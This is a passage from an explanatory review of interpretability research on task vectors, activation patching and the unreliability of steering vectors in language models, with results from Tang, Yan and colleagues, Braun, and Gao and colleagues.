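$$\tilde h=h_{\text{corrupted}}+P\,(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

where $P$ keeps only the component in the chosen subspace. Their subspace had 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions.

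| What they copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| The whole state | 65.5% |

With consistent examples in the prompt, accuracy was 66.0%, so the subspace recovers 78.8% of the difference. Another test copied in the state for a different relation to see whether the model would switch to it. The model switched 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace. With a random subspace of the same size, it switched 2.3% of the time, about as often as with no intervention (2.5%), so the size of the subspace doesn't explain its effect.

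This differs from adding a function vector because the copied component comes from a run on the same query and changes with it. The component may carry the answer "Paris" as well as, or instead of, the instruction to name a capital. Three details suggest that it does. Layer 30 is near the end of the model's computation. Copying the whole state had almost no effect before layer 15, although function vectors often work best well before the middle of a model. Tang and colleagues find the subspace from the covariance between the states and a matrix of targets. If the targets recorded only which of the 34 relations applied, the subspace could have at most 34 dimensions. It has about twice as many, so the targets must contain something more, most likely the answers.

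Hendel's dummy query suggests a better test, which is to copy the component from a prompt about Japan into a prompt about France. If the model then answered "Paris", the subspace would carry the task, and if it answered "Tokyo", the subspace would carry the answer to the Japan prompt.

### Familiar tasks as corners of a triangle

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes a geometry in which single task vectors work for some tasks but not for others. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. In the simplest case, each sequence contains the rolls of one of three loaded dice, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die it is.

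They define the task vector $\theta_k$ for die $k$ as the average state on long sequences from that die, minus the average over all dice. At most layers and positions, the state is then close to

$$h\approx\mu+\sum_k\beta_k\theta_k+\nu,\qquad \beta_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\beta_k=1,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\nu$ depends only on the current token. With three tasks, the possible mixtures fill a triangle with one task vector at each corner. (For any number of tasks the shape is called a simplex.) The weights $\beta_k$ closely follow the probability that an ideal observer would give each die. As the evidence accumulates, the state moves from the middle of the triangle towards one corner.

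To check that the model uses this geometry, Yan and colleagues replaced the mixture in the state with one they chose. The predictions moved towards those for the chosen mixture. The KL divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences where each token depends on the one before it. Moving the corners to wrong places in the same plane gave divergences of 0.14 to 0.20, so it matters which directions within the plane represent which task.

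A model cannot handle a task it has never seen just by mixing tasks it knows. Yan and colleagues also trained models on three common tasks and a large number of rare ones. These models learned to handle new tasks from statistics of the sequence, such as how often each number had come up. This information lay in a second subspace, almost perpendicular to the first. The table shows how much of the benefit of context a model lost when the researchers suppressed the part of the state in either subspace. A loss above 100% means the model did worse than with no context.

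| Data | Task vectors: common tasks | Task vectors: new tasks | Second subspace: common tasks | Second subspace: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Dependent tokens | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The damage is highly selective in both directions. In these small models, then, adding a task vector can push the state towards a task the model already knows, but the model handles new tasks largely by other means.

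Another artificial language has no usable task vectors. Yan and colleagues hid a string of 20 balanced brackets among random tokens, so what may come next can depend on all the earlier brackets. Even among sequences with the same hidden string and the same last three brackets, the model's states varied widely wherever it had to match a distant bracket. The number of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variation unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left about 3% unexplained. An average over many such states would mix different points in the computation. For the same reason, a single fixed vector may fail on tasks that require a model to track a long, changing history.

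The evidence from large language models is weaker because Yan and colleagues observed the models' states without intervening on them. In 12 models with up to eight billion parameters, they compared ordinary word tasks from Todd's collection with versions that apply an unnatural change to the query or the answer. As the number of examples grew, states for the ordinary tasks generally moved towards the matching corner of the triangle, while states for the altered tasks stayed almost entirely outside its plane. A fourth ordinary task would probably also lie mostly outside a plane fitted to three others, so this result does not necessarily mean that the models use a second mode of inference. A better test would compare the altered tasks with ordinary tasks that were not used to define the plane.

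### Why steering a behaviour fails on some prompts

The clearest work on predicting failures concerns behaviours, such as personality traits, rather than tasks learned from examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each question, Braun subtracted the model's state after the other answer from its state after the answer that shows the behaviour. The steering vector is the average of these differences over 250 questions.

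On about a third of new questions, the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the other answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two measurements on the training data helped predict which behaviours would be hard to steer.

The first is how well the individual differences agree in direction with their average. Suppose two questions give the differences $(1,4)$ and $(1,-4)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, which is about a quarter as long as either and points well away from both. The differences $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same average, but it is much closer to both in direction. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours easiest to steer and more than four times as long for the hardest.

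The second is how far apart the states for the two kinds of answer are along the steering vector. When the two groups overlap, the same shift can't move every state from one group to the other. Braun also found that a classifier could fully separate the groups along a different direction, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But such a direction is almost guaranteed to exist with 1,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions, so finding one isn't good evidence that the behaviour is readable where steering fails.

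Braun extracted vectors with seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or examples, and none was clearly better than the others. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet most behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a fixed shift is often too simple for the way the model represents these behaviours.

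Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They keep the assumption that each concept has a direction but drop the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A model may represent more concepts than its states have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

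For a given prompt, Gao and colleagues take the difference between a state that expresses the target concept and the original state, and treat it as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector has one component along this axis, which moves the state towards the concept, and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component can help or hinder steering, depending on which other concepts it brings in. They call the helpful ranges of perpendicular directions "sensitive sectors".

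They prove that the axis and the steering vector together don't determine these sectors. For example, suppose three concepts have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A difference of $(1,1)$ could be one unit of the third concept, or one unit each of the first two. If the third concept is the target, the same difference could therefore come from changing only the target or from changing only the other two concepts.

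Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2-7B-Chat, using another language model to judge the outputs. As they had predicted, shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector delayed the concept's appearance but kept the text coherent for longer. They also checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths. In Gemma the correlation was −0.034, so similarity between axes did not help predict when steering would work.

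Failures may still be predictable from the prompt's original state, which anyone running the model can inspect and which might contain the missing information. The proof rules out only predictions that use just the axis and the steering vector. Gao and colleagues describe the cylinder as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly. They also doubt Braun's second measurement, separation along the steering vector, because it doesn't reflect the sideways part, and they cite work in which it failed to predict steering. They consider agreement in direction a better predictor.

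That measurement would be easy to try on function vectors. For each query, one would subtract the zero-shot state from the state with examples, then check how well the differences agree across queries. Flipping case would be a good first test. If examples push the state towards upper case for "a" and towards lower case for "A", the two differences should largely cancel, leaving an average that is short compared with that of a one-way task.
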